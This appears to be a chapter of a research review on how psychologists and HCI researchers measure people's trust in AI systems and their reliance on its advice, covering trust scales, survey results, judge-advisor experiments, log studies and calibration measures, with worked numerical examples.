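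Believing that an AI wrote something does not seem to make reviewers careless. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, varying the labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without. Reviewers scanned labelled code as thoroughly as unlabelled code and spent longer looking at it, up to 60% longer for more complex code. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score how many the participants found, so the extra time may not have helped.

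Expertise seems to partly protect reviewers. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still gave a wrong rating more than half of the time. Researchers can't randomly assign experience, so another trait of senior radiologists, such as greater confidence, may explain some of the difference. Expertise is also specific to a field. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Like Chan and colleagues, they warn that people may lose skills they no longer use, which would make today's detection rates a poor guide to later ones.

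## How do questionnaires measure trust in AI?

People may approve an agent's actions for reasons other than trust, so researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications that measure trust in AI use questionnaires.

Most of these questionnaires are scales, which measure one attitude through several statements, called items. The answer to any single item depends partly on how the person happened to read it, and averaging the answers to several items reduces this effect.

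### Scoring an answer sheet

The most common trust scale in research on people and AI is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate its twelve items from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Suppose the developer fills it in about her coding agent:

| No. | Item | Her answer | Score for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent is deceptive | 2 | 6 |
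| 2 | The agent behaves in an underhanded manner | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | I am suspicious of the agent's intent, action or output | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | I am wary of the agent | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | The agent's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | I am confident in the agent | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | The agent provides security | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | The agent has integrity | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | The agent is dependable | 5 | 5 |
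| 10 | The agent is reliable | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | I can trust the agent | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | I am familiar with the agent | 7 | 7 |

A high answer to any of the first five items means low trust, so the researcher reverses the answers to those items by subtracting each from 8. The scores then add up to 57, an average of 4.75. Without the reversal, the average would be 4.42, and her suspicion would raise her trust score.

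This sheet replaces the word "system" in the original items with "agent". Researchers often make such changes but, as Scharowski and colleagues point out, rarely check whether the altered scale still works.

### How researchers build and test a scale

Questionnaire items are harder to select and check than to write. For *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 60 candidate items. They used software to remove items that were too similar or did not group consistently with others, which left 28. Ten experts then judged whether each item was relevant to trust or distrust, and the researchers kept the ten items that at least nine experts approved. Thirty members of the public checked that the wording was clear.

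The next test is internal consistency, which is how closely people's answers to the items agree. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = [*k* ÷ (*k* − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)]

Here *k* is the number of items, and variance measures how much people differ in their answers. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the totals vary more and alpha moves towards 1. Kopka and colleagues treat values above 0.75 as acceptable.

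When the items have similar variances, alpha depends only on how many there are and on the average correlation between them, *r*:

α ≈ *k*·*r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*]

The five trust items that Kopka and colleagues kept have an average correlation of 0.75, so alpha is 3.75 ÷ 4, or 0.94. A high alpha does not prove that a scale measures only one thing. Under the same formula, twelve items in two groups of six, with correlations of 0.7 within each group and none between the groups, would still have an alpha of 0.85.

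Factor analysis addresses this problem by finding items that people answer alike and explaining the pattern with a few underlying quantities, called factors. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. Exploratory analysis estimates the number of factors from the data, while confirmatory analysis tests a structure the researcher chose beforehand. Two common measures of how well the structure fits the data are the comparative fit index (CFI), which should be at least 0.95, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be below 0.06, although some researchers accept 0.08.

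A scale can pass all these tests and still measure something other than trust, such as how much people like the product. Researchers also test criterion validity, whether the scores agree with something outside the questionnaire. For example, people should give higher scores to a system that works than to one that fails, and people who give a system higher scores should be more willing to follow its advice.

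### One score or two on the Jian scale

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so a single average would measure both. Scharowski and colleagues tested this idea with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched videos of a chatbot and an automated car, one working and one failing, and rated both systems. The failing chatbot said the sky was brown, and the failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian.

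A one-factor model fitted the answers poorly (CFI = 0.89, RMSEA = 0.16). Exploratory analysis suggested separate factors for trust and distrust, and identified two weak items. "I am wary" loaded about equally on both factors. "I am familiar" had little in common with the other items, which is unsurprising, since a person can be familiar with a machine without trusting it.

Without those two items, the two-factor version had a CFI of 0.96, but its RMSEA was still 0.11. When the researchers analysed the four kinds of video separately, the fit was adequate only for the failing chatbot. They call this version's quality "somewhat acceptable" and strongly advise against combining all the items into one score. By their method, the developer's trust is 4.67 and her distrust is 3.0.

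The scale distinguished a working chatbot from a failing one. Average trust was 4.5 for the working chatbot and 1.8 for the failing one, while average distrust was 2.1 and 4.6, respectively. This was an easy test, and it doesn't show whether the scale could distinguish an agent that fails on 3% of tasks from one that fails on 5%.

The eight-item Trust Scale for the AI Context, by Hoffman and colleagues, may be a better choice for someone who needs only a single trust score. A one-factor model fitted responses to the scale well in the same experiment, with a CFI of 0.99 and an RMSEA of 0.07. The scale does not measure distrust separately.

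McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, viewed Jian's twelve items more favourably, calling them the Trust in Automation Scale. In each of two studies, 270 people read about an AI system, such as a self-driving car or a shopping assistant. One study varied the system's performance and the other its integrity. For example, a poor assistant recommended a phone plan with bad reception, and a dishonest one put sponsored plans first without saying so. Participants trusted the better systems more in every comparison, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, and the scale's alpha was 0.94.

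McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they still average all twelve items. They argue that the high alpha suggests the items measure a similar thing. For the reason given above, that is weak evidence. Their better argument is that every distrust item is also a negative statement, so the two factors may reflect how people respond to negative statements rather than two separate attitudes. Some people agree with almost any statement, and others don't notice when an item is worded negatively. Either habit can produce two factors even when the items measure a single attitude.

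Twelve items are too many to ask repeatedly while someone is working, so McGrath and colleagues made a short form from three of the strongest: "I am confident in the system", "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system". They tested it against the full scale with another 362 people. The short form's alpha was 0.97, and its scores reflected the assistant's dishonesty even though none of the three items mentions integrity. They tested whether scores predicted people's intention to use a system but did not test actual use.

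Scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable. The poorly performing assistant averaged 3.5 on the full scale and 2.7 on the short form, in separate groups of people. The developer's answers average 4.75 on the full scale and 5.33 on the short form. A company that switched versions between surveys could therefore record a change in trust even if trust had stayed the same.

### Scales for language models

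Jian's items do not mention conversation or advice. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, designed the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI) for systems that talk. They borrowed a distinction from research on colleagues at work between affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond, and cognitive trust, which rests on a judgment of competence. They surveyed 1,000 people in the United States, but their factor analysis covers only the 521 who had used a language model. Three of the eight original items loaded on both factors, and the researchers dropped two of those three. Respondents rate the remaining six items from 1 to 5:

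| Factor | What the item expresses |
|---|---|
| Closeness (affective) | Dismay if conversations with a language model suddenly stopped |
| Closeness (affective) | Confidence that it will respond caringly to worries about wellbeing |
| Closeness (affective) | Spending plenty of time on improving one's prompts |
| Reliance (cognitive) | Confidence that its carelessness won't make one's job harder |
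| Reliance (cognitive) | Trusting its results overall but always having the last word |
| Reliance (cognitive) | Trusting language models more than other people |

The two-factor model fitted well, with a CFI of 0.995 and an RMSEA of 0.046. Alpha was 0.89 for closeness and 0.78 for reliance. But the factors correlated at 0.94, so either one accounts for about 88% of the variation in the other. De Duro and colleagues treat them as separate because theory distinguishes them and because they relate differently to some other traits. The second reason is weak because the differences are small. For example, cognitive flexibility was related only to reliance, with a correlation of 0.07.

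Several items are also doubtful measures of trust. A person may spend time on prompts because her job requires it or because the model keeps misunderstanding her. In TILLMI, "reliance" means an opinion about language models, not acting on their output. Agreeing with the item about the last word raises the trust score, although a developer who says she always has the last word is describing oversight. De Duro and colleagues suspect that many people responded only to the item's opening words about trusting the results. The only item to mention hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) was one of the two dropped.

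Kopka and colleagues built TAIGHA to measure trust in a single piece of health advice. They gave each of 385 UK adults a description of a patient's symptoms and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or wait. Participants then read AI-generated advice on the case, chose again, and rated these ten items from 1 to 5:

| Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|
| I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice | I feel uncomfortable with the idea of following the AI's advice |
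| The AI provides advice that should lead to better health | I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks |
| I feel a sense of trust toward the AI's advice | I feel distressed about relying on the AI's advice |
| I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice | I feel tense about taking the AI's advice into account |
| I believe the AI's advice will help me make good health decisions | The idea of trusting this AI advice makes me uneasy |

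Alpha was 0.94 for trust and 0.93 for distrust. A two-factor model, with a CFI of 0.98 and an RMSEA of 0.07, fitted better than a one-factor model. The short version, TAIGHA-S, keeps the last two trust items in the table and the distrust items about health risks and feeling tense. Its alphas are 0.88 for trust and 0.84 for distrust.

The scale achieves its high consistency with several items that mean nearly the same thing, and Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that it covers a narrow range of what trust might include. The trust items also averaged between 3.6 and 3.8 out of 5, which leaves limited room to distinguish people with high trust from those with very high trust.

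### Why trust and distrust may need separate scores

Low trust can mean suspicion or a lack of experience. Someone who has never used the coding agent might answer 2 to all twelve of Jian's items, because she has no reason to trust or distrust it. A colleague who has seen it do both very good and very bad work might answer 6 to all of them. Once the distrust items are reversed, her average is 3.7 and his is 4.3, both close to the midpoint of 4. Separate scores for trust and distrust would both be low for her and high for him.

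Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. This person sensibly uses the poems and always checks the references. If a questionnaire asked about poems and references separately, one trust score for each could describe this person as well as a trust score and a distrust score would. Measuring distrust separately from trust is therefore most useful when the questions have to cover a system as a whole.

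Trust and distrust are also associated with different emotions. In the video experiment, trust correlated with positive emotions at 0.40, while distrust correlated with them at −0.14. Distrust was more closely related to negative emotions, at 0.46. If the two attitudes are distinct, a change to a product could affect one without affecting the other. Kopka and colleagues suggest that citing sources might reduce distrust without increasing trust, but they did not test this.

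The main argument against scoring trust and distrust separately is that one usually falls as the other rises. The correlation was −0.67 in the video experiment and −0.84 between the two TAIGHA factors. The first row of the TAIGHA table also supports McGrath and colleagues' suspicion about wording, because feeling comfortable and feeling uncomfortable about following the same advice are nearly opposites but belong to different factors.

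Scharowski and colleagues say that their experiment can't settle whether trust and distrust are separate factors. A better test would include negatively worded trust items, such as "I hesitate to rely on the agent", and positively worded distrust items, such as "I feel safe from harm when the agent acts". If people's answers grouped by wording rather than meaning, the two factors would be an artefact of the wording. Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to report both scores, because readers can average them later but can't recover them from an average.

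### Disposition, one system and one answer

People also answer differently when asked about machines in general, a particular system, or one of its outputs. The developer may be wary of machines, trust her coding agent because its last ten repairs worked, and distrust the repair it has just proposed because it changes the tax rules. These attitudes are consistent, but a survey about only one of them would not measure the other two.

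McGrath and colleagues measured people's general disposition to trust machines with items such as "My tendency to trust machines is high". In their first study, the correlation between this disposition and trust in a particular system was between 0.41 and 0.67 when the system had performed well, and close to zero when it had performed badly. The tendency to trust other people was mostly unrelated to trust in the AI systems.

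Trust in a single answer also differs from trust in a system as a whole. The TAIGHA trust score correlated at 0.67 with Jian's scale, so each accounts for less than half of the variation in the other. Only ratings of individual answers can reveal discrimination, a person's ability to trust correct outputs more than wrong ones. TILLMI can't measure this because its items are about language models in general.

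Many scales also mix beliefs about a system with trust in it. McGrath and colleagues' short form, for example, includes both "The system is reliable", which describes the system, and "I can trust the system", which describes the person's attitude. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) consider the two distinct but doubt that questionnaires can or should fully separate them.

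The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a questionnaire by Schaefer that has people estimate how often a robot will meet certain criteria, such as functioning successfully. Researchers can compare these estimates with the robot's actual performance, which they can't do with a score such as 5.3 out of 7. If someone answers 90% and the robot succeeds 70% of the time, the estimate is 20 points too high.

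### What opinion surveys ask

Surveys of the general population rarely have room for a full trust scale and usually report trust as a percentage. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. They found that 54% were wary of trusting AI, although 72% accepted its use. Two in three employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating it.

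Those results do not show that wary people skip the checks, because the 54% is a share of all respondents and the two in three is a share of employees only. The second figure also cannot be converted into the share of AI outputs that people check, because an employee who checks most answers but sometimes uses one unchecked could be among the two in three.

The word "wary" also includes people who are unsure. In advanced economies, 39% trusted AI, and the other three in five were unwilling to trust it or unsure. Desmarais (2025) reported the survey, which ran from November 2024 to January 2025, under the headline *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust it*. The headline doesn't mention people who are unsure. They do not trust AI either, but most readers will take the headline to mean distrust. Desmarais also writes that a vast majority of people use AI every day, whereas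 the survey found that 66% use it regularly.

Other surveys show how much the result depends on the question and on who answers it:

| Survey | What people said they trust | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 47 countries | AI systems | 46% |
| Reuters Institute, 6 countries | AI search answers, among people who see them | 50% |
| Reuters Institute, 6 countries | ChatGPT | 29% |
| EY, 23 markets | Companies to protect the data their AI uses | 57% |
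| EY, 23 markets | Organisations to follow their own AI principles | 48% |

The surveys covered different countries at different times, so comparisons within a single survey are safest. According to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 50% of people who encounter AI answers in search results trust them, but 29% of respondents trust ChatGPT. Fewer than 10% trust most of the smaller brands, mainly because few people have heard of them. Low trust in a brand can therefore reflect ignorance, just as a low score on a scale can. A third of respondents said they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never do.

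The consultancy EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) surveyed more than 18,000 people. Its chart puts trust in companies to protect data at 57%, but in its text, the share who trust governments or companies to do this is less than half. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a survey by the pollster Morning Consult that asks whether people trust an AI brand "to do the right thing". These questions are about a company's conduct, so a developer could reasonably answer no while believing that the company's agent writes excellent code.

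Trust scores are also hard to compare between countries. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI, 18 percentage points more than in advanced ones. Everett and colleagues caution that such gaps may partly reflect who took the survey and how people in different cultures use rating scales. With a multi-item scale, researchers can test whether the items relate to each other in the same way in each country. They can't do this with a single question, but they can still use one to track change within a country if they keep the wording the same.

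## How is reliance measured, and does it match reported trust?

Questionnaires record what people say about an AI system, but reliance is behaviour, so researchers measure it by recording what people do with the system's output. They also need to know what the same people would have done without that output, because someone who gives the same answer as the AI may have reached it alone.

### Deciding before and after the advice

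Experiments on reliance most often use the judge-advisor design. A person (the judge) makes a decision, sees advice from an AI (the advisor), and decides again. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed had people decide in these steps. Four showed the advice from the start, and some of those four also used the stepwise version.

Three simple measures describe how far people follow the advice:

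agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

switch rate = decisions changed to match the advice ÷ decisions that at first differed from it

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to collect because it doesn't require a first decision before people see the AI's advice. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) used it as a behavioural measure of trust. But it also counts people who would have made the same choice anyway. In the experiment for the TAIGHA health advice scale, 239 of the 385 participants had already chosen what the AI went on to recommend. An agreement rate would count those who kept their choice as following the AI, while a switch rate uses only the other 146 participants.

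Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first numerical estimate toward the advice. Suppose the developer expects a repair to take 10 hours, her agent estimates 20, and she settles on 14. The weight is (14 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10), or 0.4. It would be 0 if she had ignored the agent and 1 if she had adopted its estimate. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. If the agent had estimated 11 hours and she had settled on 12, the weight would be 2, although she changed her estimate by only two hours. Averages can also mislead, because the mean is 0.5 both when everyone moves halfway to the advice and when half the group adopts it and half ignores it.

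The judge-advisor design can itself change how people behave. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people relied less on wrong advice when they had to think first. Developers rarely write their own repair before reading the agent's, so judge-advisor experiments may understate reliance in daily work. People also change their minds on a second look without any advice. To separate that effect from the effect of the advice, an experiment needs a comparison group that decides twice without seeing the AI's answer.

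### Reliance on right and wrong advice

None of these measures takes account of whether the advice was correct. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) define appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. They split it into two measures, whose formulas appear in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024):

relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first decisions followed by right advice

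relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

Suppose a loan officer approves or rejects 100 applications. In 60 cases her first decision matches the AI's and she keeps it. Both are right in 54 of these and wrong in 6. In another 30 cases her first decision is wrong and the AI's is right. She corrects 21 of these, so her relative AI reliance is 70%. In the remaining 10 her first decision is right and the AI's is wrong. She keeps only 4 of these decisions, so her relative self-reliance is 40%.

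She ends up agreeing with the AI in 60 + 21 + 6 = 87 cases. An agreement rate of 87% seems sensible for an AI that is right 84% of the time, but it conceals the six correct decisions she gave up. A colleague with the same first decisions could have the same agreement rate and do much better:

| | Loan officer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected after right advice | 21 of 30 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |
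| Correct decisions kept after wrong advice | 4 of 10 (40%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Switch rate | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 27 of 40 (67.5%) |
| Agreement rate | 87% | 87% |
| Correct final decisions | 79 | 87 |

The loan officer would have made 84 correct decisions by copying the AI every time, five more than she made using her own judgment. Her colleague made three more correct decisions than copying the AI would have produced. When the loan officer disagreed with the AI, she switched to its answer 70% of the time when it was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong, so she could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

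Neither measure counts the six applications that she and the AI both got wrong. The AI's agreement may have reassured her in those cases. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. Relative self-reliance also becomes harder to measure as AI improves, because it rarely gives wrong advice. With only 10 such cases, the 95% confidence interval around the officer's 40% runs from about 17% to 69%.

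The same masking occurs in real experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

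The two measures can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people corrected more of their own errors when explanations included examples than when they only listed the important features of a case. But people shown examples also abandoned more of their correct decisions than people who saw no explanation, which a study reporting only corrected errors would have missed. The sizes of both effects are very uncertain, with intervals that run from about 1% or less to 25% or more.

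Researchers have not agreed on standard measures. Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 studies into three conceptions of appropriate reliance. Seven studies found that an intervention such as an explanation made reliance more appropriate, five found that it made reliance less appropriate, and six found no clear effect. Differences in the measures may explain some of that disagreement.

### What logs add

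Experiments usually cover a few decisions that have no consequences for the person making them, while logs record what people do in their own work. The developer's log could show whether she asked the agent a follow-up question, opened the files it had changed, ran the tests before accepting its code, and later edited that code.

Edits are easy to count but hard to interpret. If an AI agent writes 200 lines of code and a programmer changes 30, she has kept 85% of them, perhaps because they were good or perhaps because she never read them. Some of the 30 changes may fix errors, while others may only rename a variable to suit her taste.

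The largest body of evidence on conversations comes from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), which analysed two public collections of chats with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. A language model classified users' replies to each answer as checking, challenging or accepting it. Checking meant asking for a source or asking whether the assistant was sure, challenging meant disputing the answer or offering a correction, and accepting meant carrying on without visibly doing either. Of the 368,644 replies that responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% were checks or challenges.

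Conversations varied widely around this average. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were nearly three times as likely to fall in that tenth as those that began with a writing request. Users who had just questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, mostly because some conversations contain much more questioning throughout than others.

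The 28.7% isn't the share of answers that people verified. If a user opens a cited page, asks a colleague or tries a recipe, the chat doesn't show it, and Biswas and Lin's method counts her as accepting the answer if she then continues the conversation. The study also excludes answers that received no reply, so it tends to miss the last answer in a conversation, which may be the one the user acted on. Asking the assistant whether it is sure counts as a check, even though the reply comes from the system whose answer is in doubt.

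The classification adds some error. A human reviewer agreed with the model on 89% of the replies it labelled as checks and 92% of those it labelled as challenges, so the model probably identified real checks or challenges in about 26% of all replies. Nobody measured how many it missed. The people in the sample also chose to publish or donate their conversations, so they may question AI more or less than other people do.

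An experiment can log some of the checking that a chat record doesn't capture. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants either used the verdict or said that more research was needed, and they could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The log records whether they opened the documents, but not how carefully they read them.

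Researchers can also ask people about checking that leaves no record. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a questionnaire by Hou and colleagues on how people use AI when solving problems, with separate scores for reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. Its questions are about behaviour, so it comes closer to measuring reliance than a trust scale does, but people may not notice their thoughtless use or may not want to admit it.

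### Reported trust and behaviour in the same people

The TAIGHA experiment used the judge-advisor design, with the questionnaires at the end. Kopka and colleagues counted someone as relying on the advice if they switched to it. Among the 146 people whose first choice differed from the AI's, switching correlated with the questionnaires as follows:

| Questionnaire | Correlation with switching | 95% interval | Share of variance |
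|---|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA trust items | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 | 12% |
| Jian's scale for automated systems | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 | 6% |
| TAIGHA distrust items | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 | 4% |
| General disposition to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 | 0.5% |

These figures come from the version published in July 2026. The preprint by Kopka and colleagues had put the first correlation at 0.37.

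The last column is the correlation squared, which is the share of the variation in switching that the questionnaire score accounts for. The TAIGHA trust score leaves about 88% of that variation unaccounted for, but this figure makes the link sound weaker than it is in practice. If half of the participants had switched, a correlation of 0.35 would mean that about 64% of those with above-average trust switched, compared with 36% of the rest. For general disposition, the correlation of 0.07 would mean a split of about 53% to 47%, so it barely predicts what a person will do with one piece of advice.

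Trust questions seem to predict a decision better when they match it more closely. The gap between 0.35 and 0.24 is weak evidence for this by itself, because a standard test shows that a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The correlations may also be inflated because participants rated their trust after deciding, and someone who has just taken advice has a reason to say that she trusts it.

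Warren and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.425, between participants' trust in the fact-checking system and how often they used its verdicts. Trust accounted for about 18% of the variance in use. But the paper also reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups that made up the sample: −0.35 for people who saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, −0.17 for those who saw explanations of its verdict, and −0.35 for those who saw no explanation.

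The four correlations can't all be right. The overall correlation is positive, while the correlation within each of the three groups is negative. This pattern, known as Simpson's paradox, is possible only when the groups differ greatly, with the more trusting groups also following the AI much more often. These groups were nearly alike. Their average trust was 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, and participants used 52%, 58% and 54% of the verdicts. The paper's test statistics imply that differences between groups could add only about 0.01 to the overall correlation.

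The paper does not explain the conflict, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis by one of its co-authors, reprints the figures. The most likely explanation is a mix-up. The paper may present the group results for use of evidence under the heading for agreement. Weighted by group size, the three negative correlations average −0.29, exactly the correlation the paper reports between trust and use of evidence. Only the data could confirm this, but the paper's regression analysis and written conclusion both support the positive figure. If the results were mixed up, people with more trust accepted more verdicts and used the evidence less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

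Trust also predicted reliance in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). In the experiment, 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended for a fictional flood barrier. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. Most of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it. Every participant talked to an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have changed their minds without that conversation.

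Contrary to the general pattern, people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more. They may have found its arguments convincing on their merits, regardless of how much they trusted the assistant. The scenario had no correct answer, so neither accepting nor rejecting the assistant's case was a mistake.

*Right, No Matter Why* (2023), an older experiment on health questions, found a weaker connection. Stated trust correlated only weakly with accepting a model's advice, and the correlation shrank as the advice became more plausible. Among people who received obviously bad advice, 42% complained about its quality, yet between 40% and 78% of the same group moved towards it.

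### Students who distrust AI and use it heavily

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students while they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors, who knew the subject and where learners struggle. They trusted AI less, describing it as shallow, weak at mathematics and prone to making things up. But they said they used AI heavily and avoided asking the people they trusted, for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. One pointed out that AI was the only option at two in the morning. Another said they could check its answers in private "without anyone judging me".

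Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. Their interviews are good evidence that a person can distrust AI and still use it a lot, but they don't show that trust has no effect. The eight students were comparing two sources of help, and those who trusted AI most may still have used it the most, as in the larger experiments. Pal and colleagues also recorded what the students said about their habits but did not observe them. A student who asks AI a question and then checks the answer has used it without necessarily relying on it.

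### Why trust and reliance come apart

Convenience explains much of what the students described. At night they can either use an AI they doubt or get no help at all, so even low trust may be enough for them to use it. Social barriers have a similar effect because they make the trusted alternative harder to use. A more accurate AI would do little to reduce this kind of use, and Pal and colleagues suggest anonymous channels to human teachers instead.

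An experiment by Warren and colleagues supports the view that effort affects how often people check. They randomly assigned people to three groups. Of those who saw no written explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Average trust was about the same in all three groups, with no detectable difference. The explanations reduced checking, probably because they had already summarised the documents. Warren and colleagues also note that in earlier studies, where checking meant leaving the page, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on sources. Those studies used different tasks, so the extra effort may not account for the whole difference.

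Part of the gap may come from poor measurement. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the behaviour measure)

Reliability means how consistently a measure gives the same result for the same person. The TAIGHA trust items have a consistency of 0.94, so noise in the questionnaire can't have lowered the correlation much. The behaviour measure was a single decision about one patient, which also depended on that patient's symptoms and on how sure the participant was at first. If its reliability were only 0.3, an observed correlation of 0.35 would correspond to a true one of about 0.66. Nobody has measured that reliability, so the 0.66 only illustrates how much relying on a single decision could lower the observed correlation. The stronger correlation in the fact-checking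 study is consistent with this explanation, since each participant there made eight decisions.

Kopka and colleagues add that their measure covers only part of reliance. Participants had to choose one of three options, even if they would have phoned a doctor to confirm the advice, waited a day or followed half of it. Trust may affect those responses more than it affects the final choice.

### Why keep asking about trust?

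Raees and Papangelis argue that trust scores don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately, and the evidence supports this. Someone who accepts only good advice and someone who accepts all advice can both report high trust.

Behaviour alone doesn't show why someone relies on an agent. A developer who accepts every change because she trusts the agent produces the same log as a colleague who doubts it but has a deadline to meet. Seeing some of the agent's failures might make the first developer more careful, but her colleague already expects failures and needs more time. A short trust questionnaire could distinguish the two cases.

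Trust can also change when people aren't free to change their behaviour. If a company requires its staff to use an agent, usage will stay at 100% even after a series of bad mistakes. A fall in reported trust would then be an early sign that people may abandon the agent, or work around it, once they have a choice.

A measure of trust could also be used to adapt the AI's behaviour to the person. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing explanations that support the AI's answer only when the user's trust is low, which requires measuring trust at that moment. It hypothesises that people would then reject less good advice, and that their acceptance of bad advice would rise less than if everyone saw the explanations. Showing them to everyone risks persuading people who already trust the AI too much.

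Kopka and colleagues, who built their scale to predict behaviour, recommend measuring actual behaviour alongside trust whenever possible. The most informative study would measure trust before the second decision, record several decisions per person, and include both right and wrong advice. Researchers could then see whether people with high trust follow the AI more often in general or mainly when it is right.

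## How is the match between trust and reliability calculated?

A person's average trust can match a system's average reliability even if she trusts it for the wrong tasks or at the wrong times. Lee and See therefore describe three properties of well-placed trust. Calibration is how closely her trust matches what the system can do. Resolution is how finely her trust varies with differences in the system's capability. Specificity is how much her trust depends on the particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole.

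Suppose the developer's agent gets 98% of text corrections right but only 60% of changes to tax rules, and she gives it equal numbers of both. She expects it to succeed at 82% of the text corrections and 76% of the tax changes. Her trust looks perfectly calibrated if we compare only averages, because her average expectation and the agent's average success rate are both 79%. But she underestimates the agent by 16 points on text corrections and overestimates it by 16 points on tax changes. Her trust has poor resolution because it differs by only 6 points between the two kinds of task, while the agent's reliability differs by 38 points.

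If she applied one figure of 79% to everything the agent does, her trust would also lack what Lee and See call functional specificity. Trust has temporal specificity if it changes soon after reliability does. Her trust should rise after an update makes the agent much better at tax rules, and fall when she moves the agent to a project where it has less information. To measure either kind of specificity, a researcher can compare trust with reliability separately for each task or each week, so that overtrust in one doesn't cancel out undertrust in another.

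### Gap, calibration error and discrimination

More detailed measures require a rating for each answer. Suppose people see 100 answers from an AI and say how likely each one is to be correct. Three calculations then describe how well their trust fits:

gap = mean trust − accuracy

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × difference between mean trust and accuracy in the group, ignoring its sign)

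discrimination = chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives more trust than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half

The simplest measure is the gap between a person's average trust rating and the percentage of the AI's answers that were correct. A positive gap means too much trust and a negative gap too little. To calculate the calibration error, the researcher groups answers that received similar ratings, such as all those between 90% and 100%, and compares each group's average rating with the percentage of its answers that were correct. Another measure, AUROC, shows how well a person's ratings separate correct answers from wrong ones. It is 0.5 for someone who can't tell them apart and 1 for someone who always trusts correct answers more than wrong ones.

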